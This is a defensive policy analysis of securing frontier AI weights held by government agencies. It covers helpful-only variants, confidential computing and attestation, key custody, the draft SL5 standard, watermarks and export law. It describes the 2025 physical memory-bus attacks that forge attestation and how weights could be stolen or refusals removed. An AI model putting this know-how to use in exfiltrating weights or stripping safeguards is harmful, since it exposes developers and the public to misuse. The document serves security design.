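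An agency that needs different weights does not necessarily need helpful-only weights. It could use the ordinary model for a month, with exemptions, and record which requests the model refuses. If all the refusals concern malware and classified documents, the developer has no reason to train the model to stop refusing requests about nerve agents.

The developer could also store the change that removes refusals in a separate file called an adapter, a small set of numbers that the software adds to the weights when the model runs. Someone who stole only the main file would get a model that still refuses. But adapters mostly help with accidents, because an adapter 1% the size of a one-terabyte model is 10 gigabytes, which an office connection can send in under two minutes, and a skilled thief could train a replacement in days.

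### Fewer copies in fewer places

Premise 2, that government use puts copies outside the developer's custody, does not hold if the developer runs the model itself. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates controlled access for a limited set of users as high in technological readiness, meaning that there is no technical hurdle. It rates security for model weights as only medium. OpenAI's cloud-only terms with the Pentagon are a working example of controlled access.

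Developer-run hosting keeps the weights away from an agency's insiders and contractors. It doesn't stop thieves who target the developer, whose own protection is reportedly SL3 at best. The agency also loses access to the model if the developer withdraws it or the connection fails.

For classified work, hosting still requires a new copy of the weights. An agency cannot send secret documents to an ordinary commercial data centre, so the developer has to put a copy in an approved one.

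An agency that holds weights itself can still limit the number of copies. Three laboratories, for example, share one machine at Los Alamos. This arrangement is less resilient, because a fire or a missile could destroy the only machine.

### Expiry and deletion

A contract can require deletion of the weights when the work ends, because keeping a copy the agency no longer uses brings risk and no benefit. Deletion matters most for a model trained on classified reports, which can stay sensitive for decades.

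The developer cannot easily check that the agency has deleted the weights. It can test whether someone has a file by sending a random number and asking for a calculation that needs both the number and the file. But no similar test can confirm that someone has deleted the file, because a person who secretly kept a copy can give the same answers as one who did not.

An inspector can partly test whether a single machine still holds the weights by filling all its storage with fresh random data and then asking for the data back. If the machine returns every bit, it had no room left for the weights. The test can't detect copies stored elsewhere, such as on a drive in somebody's desk.

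Large computer sites also accumulate forgotten copies of the weights, in backups and on failed disks waiting for repair. If there are 20 such places and staff clear each one with 99% reliability, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%.

If a site has only ever stored encrypted weights, destroying the key makes every stored copy useless, including forgotten ones. The remaining risk is that someone copied the key or the decrypted weights. The machine could also erase the key automatically after 30 days unless someone renews it, provided that the operator cannot turn back the machine's clock.

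### Encrypted weights and attestation

Ordinary encryption protects stored weights, but a machine has to decrypt them to run the model. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), methods for computing on data that stays encrypted are not yet practical for large models. Confidential computing instead decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read.

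A developer will want to know that its weights are going into such an environment and not into an ordinary computer that claims to be one. The check is called attestation. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design for customers' own servers, which works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them with the software that will run the model. The customer can store the encrypted file anywhere.
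2. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing one line of that software changes the fingerprint.
3. The processor and the AI chips sign reports on their state. NVIDIA fuses the signing key into each AI chip at the factory, and no software can read it.
4. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list that the developer has approved.
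5. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key into the protected environment.
6. The model runs there. The administrator can pass requests in and answers out but cannot read the weights.

A developer could release the key only to machines whose approved software runs a filtering classifier alongside the model. Even a helpful-only model would then keep an external safeguard that the site's staff could not remove. However, the agency could not update its own software without a new approval.

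NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the threats the design should stop, including an administrator who reads the machine's memory and a thief who takes weights from its disks. It does not claim that the design stops physical attacks, flaws in the software that runs the model, or a corrupt administrator of the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an unencrypted backup also defeats the design.

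Confidential computing causes only a small loss of speed when systems are well configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured systems answered requests about 1–3% more slowly and trained 10–13% more slowly. Badly configured systems slowed by 30–40%. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the commands sent to the chips and the data they send each other. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a loss of under 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one.

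Companies can already buy this kind of protection. NVIDIA's sales page *Confidential AI Solutions* gives the example of Dell and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, protecting model weights on business customers' premises. Developers could presumably supply frontier weights to an agency in the same way.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on this kind of hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker puts a small device between the computer's memory and its processor to capture data. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM and WireTap worked only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with the newer type, and the paper presenting it, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), reports that it also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips. If an attacker can forge an attestation report, the key service may send the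 key to an unprotected machine.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Xeon 6 processors, the family Asad and Grunseid used for their speed tests, among those the research covers. AMD plans no fix because it did not design its product to resist physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope.

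The attacks are not easy to carry out from outside, because the attacker has to reach the machine and take over its operating system. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access, and he quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes. A contractor's technician who replaces faulty memory has three minutes with the machine as part of the job.

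Protected hardware works well against hackers who break in over a network and administrators who have only software access. Stopping an insider who can physically tamper with the machines still requires guards, locked racks and a second person in the room. A nuclear laboratory already has these measures, but a contractor may have to add them.

### Who holds the keys

In NVIDIA's reference design, the model provider controls the decryption keys. This is a serious drawback for a defence ministry, because the developer could prevent the model from restarting by withholding the key. That would be much closer to the kill switch the Pentagon feared than anything Anthropic was shown to have. An expiring key makes the ministry more dependent on the developer, since the model stops if nobody renews the key.

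The government could hold the keys instead, so that it no longer depends on the developer, but a corrupt administrator could then release the weights. Splitting the key reduces this danger. Suppose three government offices each hold a share, and any two shares unlock the model. If each share has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least two leak is about 0.12%. If one office is destroyed, the other two shares can still unlock the model.

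An air-gapped site also needs its own verifier, because it cannot reach NVIDIA's online attestation service. Someone has to carry in the list of approved software and keep it up to date.

### Binding a model to particular machines

A key service can release the key only to named chips. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that tie weights to a single device, so the holder cannot move them to another. Gomes argues that such guarantees against cloning would prevent people from copying models covertly. An enemy who captured an encrypted drive, or an employee who took one home, would then have no device that could run the model.

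Binding protects only the key, so anyone who gets the decrypted weights out can run them on other hardware. Researchers would like to build models that work only on specific hardware even when unencrypted, but Barnett and colleagues rate this at low readiness, a grade for ideas that lack working prototypes.

Binding a model to authorised machines is also awkward for an army. If the model needs 35 chips and 5% of chips fail each year, the site will need to authorise a replacement nearly twice a year on average. A headquarters that has to move quickly needs authorised machines already in place at its new location.

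People who work on AI security want better hardware. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible measures. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and could profit from some of the recommendations.

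### What the draft SL5 standard requires

RAND recommended confidential computing, with conditions, for models that need SL4 or SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected environment must resist physical attacks, generate and store its own key, and run only audited and signed software. TEE.fail showed that current commercial hardware does not meet the requirement to resist physical attacks.

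Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, worked out in more detail what SL5 would require. They consider an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their first draft, written for the non-profit SL5 Task Force, covers only preparations that take years, such as buildings and chips. The aim is to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

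Under the draft, the weights stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines within an air-gapped network. Only tested and signed software runs there, and nobody may write code in it interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so copying out the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives.

Two people have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and two have to be present in the secure area. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so the requirement to have two present could alone take ten people with the highest level of vetting. The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, with interlocking doors, no wireless devices, almost no windows, and shielding against the radio signals that computers give off.

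Much of this suits a classified government site better than the AI companies it was written for. Such a site may already have the required rooms. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against a major state, but an agency can require government security clearances. Agencies and their contractors can also obtain NSA-certified network encryption devices, which meet a higher standard than the draft sets for companies. A site that only runs a finished model is also simpler to protect than a company that trains new ones.

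Other parts fit badly. Any computer that can reach the protected information has to be in a secure room, which might be feasible for a few dozen analysts but not for the three million employees on GenAI.mil. The limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much bigger than the answers people need from it. Someone could copy out a 10-gigabyte model meant for use in the field in one day under the 10-gigabyte daily limit considered earlier. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided what the limit should be, and acknowledge that existing AI chips do not meet their requirements.

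A contractor's unclassified cloud would meet very few of the draft's requirements. Even a contractor that met all 110 of the Pentagon's usual requirements could lack a weight enclave, a shielded room and tamper-resistant chips.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

No one can recall leaked weights, but a unique mark in each copy can show whose copy leaked. The developer can make tiny changes to each copy's weights, or train each copy to give odd answers to its own secret questions. A seven-bit mark is enough to tell 100 recipients apart. Secret questions also work when the thief offers the stolen model only through a website. If an unmarked model would give each odd answer 1% of the time, the chance of ten independent matches by accident is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

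Identifying marks in each recipient's copy are most useful when a careless or disgruntled insider's copy turns up in public. The agency then learns which site to investigate before it sends out the next model. If a state steals a model and keeps it private, there is no copy to test. Further training or compression can also damage a mark, and two recipients can compare their copies to see where they differ. Marks don't always deter insiders either, as the Mistral leak showed.

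An agency may also object to a mark that consists of a trained response to a hidden question. Such a mark is technically a backdoor, even if the response is harmless, and a government worried about suppliers manipulating its models may not want one. The agency could ask the developer to disclose the mark to a few officials, or to mark the weights without changing what the model does.

### Legal duties on the weights

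The US government briefly controlled exports of model weights themselves. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and certain allies. The department announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

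The guidance the department published with that announcement mainly covered chips. It warned, for instance, that supplying chips to train models for certain foreign military uses could require a licence. No general licence requirement for closed weights appears to have replaced the old one. The government can still act on particular models, as it did with the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even the original rule would have done little about a copy at a US agency or contractor, because it dealt with exports and not with how domestic holders guard their weights.

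US arms-export law, known as ITAR, could cover some military models. It applies to items on a munitions list and to technical data and software directly related to them. General-purpose AI models are not on the list. A model that a contractor had trained to operate a listed sonar system would probably be covered, and one that contained the technical details of a weapon might be. A helpful-only version of a commercial model probably would not be, because refusing fewer requests does not make it directly related to any particular weapon.

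If ITAR applies, the holder generally needs government permission before giving a foreign person access, even inside the United States. This should make contractors careful about who maintains their machines. It also gives them a reason to encrypt the weights, since under certain conditions sending properly encrypted unclassified data abroad does not count as an export. But ITAR cannot replace a security standard, and it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

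The European Union's AI Act goes further on security, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes its cybersecurity demands as extensive. Companies that sign commit to protecting unreleased weights against insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly what SL3 is for. They must also keep a register of where the weights are, encrypt them in storage, and screen people who can access them.

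The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army still has to protect it. A helpful-only version made only for a defence ministry most needs protection but would probably fall outside the act. This is open to argument, because the exclusion refers to systems and the security duty refers to models.

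### Three designs for one task

Suppose the military analyst now has to take the captured malware apart on a classified network. The agency could use an ordinary model, with a context permission, in an approved data centre that the developer runs. It could put encrypted helpful-only weights on its own protected hardware. Or it could let a contractor run helpful-only weights with no special protection.

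| | Permission on developer-run hosting | Encrypted helpful-only weights on government hardware | Unprotected helpful-only weights at a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft risk | One more copy of the ordinary weights, in the developer's custody | A thief needs the key, a software flaw or physical access | Anyone who copies the file has a model that complies at once |
| Continuity in wartime | Stops if the developer withdraws or the connection fails | Continues if the government holds the keys and has spare authorised machines | Continues wherever the contractor has suitable machines |
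| Secrecy from the vendor | The developer may see requests, unless protected hardware hides them | The developer sees no requests, though a key service it runs would learn when machines start | The developer sees nothing, but the contractor may see everything |

A rough calculation shows how the theft risks compare. Take the earlier window of 120 days, with a week to remove an ordinary model's refusals, and measure harm in days of use by a thief. A helpful-only copy is then worth 120 days and an ordinary one 113. Suppose that the yearly chance of theft is 1% at the developer's classified site or the government's, and 4% at the contractor, and that protected hardware stops three thefts out of four. The expected harm per year is:

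- 0.01 × 113, or about 1.1 days, for the ordinary model at the developer's site, falling to 0.3 if the developer also uses protected hardware
- 0.0025 × 120, or 0.3 days, for the encrypted helpful-only model
- 0.04 × 120, or 4.8 days, for the contractor's copy

These inputs are guesses, but they show that an encrypted helpful-only copy can be safer than an unencrypted ordinary one. Encryption matters more here than refusals. If many thieves could not remove the refusals, the ordinary model would look better. On the earlier estimate that a helpful-only copy saves thieves a quarter of the window on average, the loss would be 0.23 days a year for an encrypted ordinary copy and 0.3 for the helpful-only one.

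The developer can also monitor the ordinary model and withdraw permissions, but it cannot look for misuse if secrecy prevents it from seeing requests. A classifier inside the protected hardware could report only how many requests it blocked, leaving government staff to investigate. If the model refuses to analyse the malware despite the permission, its better security does not help the analyst. The developer could then host a version that refuses less often, but only on cybersecurity tasks.

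Encrypted weights with government-held keys are the better choice for an agency that has to keep working when the developer is unreachable or unwilling to help. The contractor's unprotected copy is cheaper to set up and runs on more kinds of machine, including older ones without protected hardware. But on the figures above, its expected harm is sixteen times as high, and most of that harm would fall on people other than the agency and the contractor.
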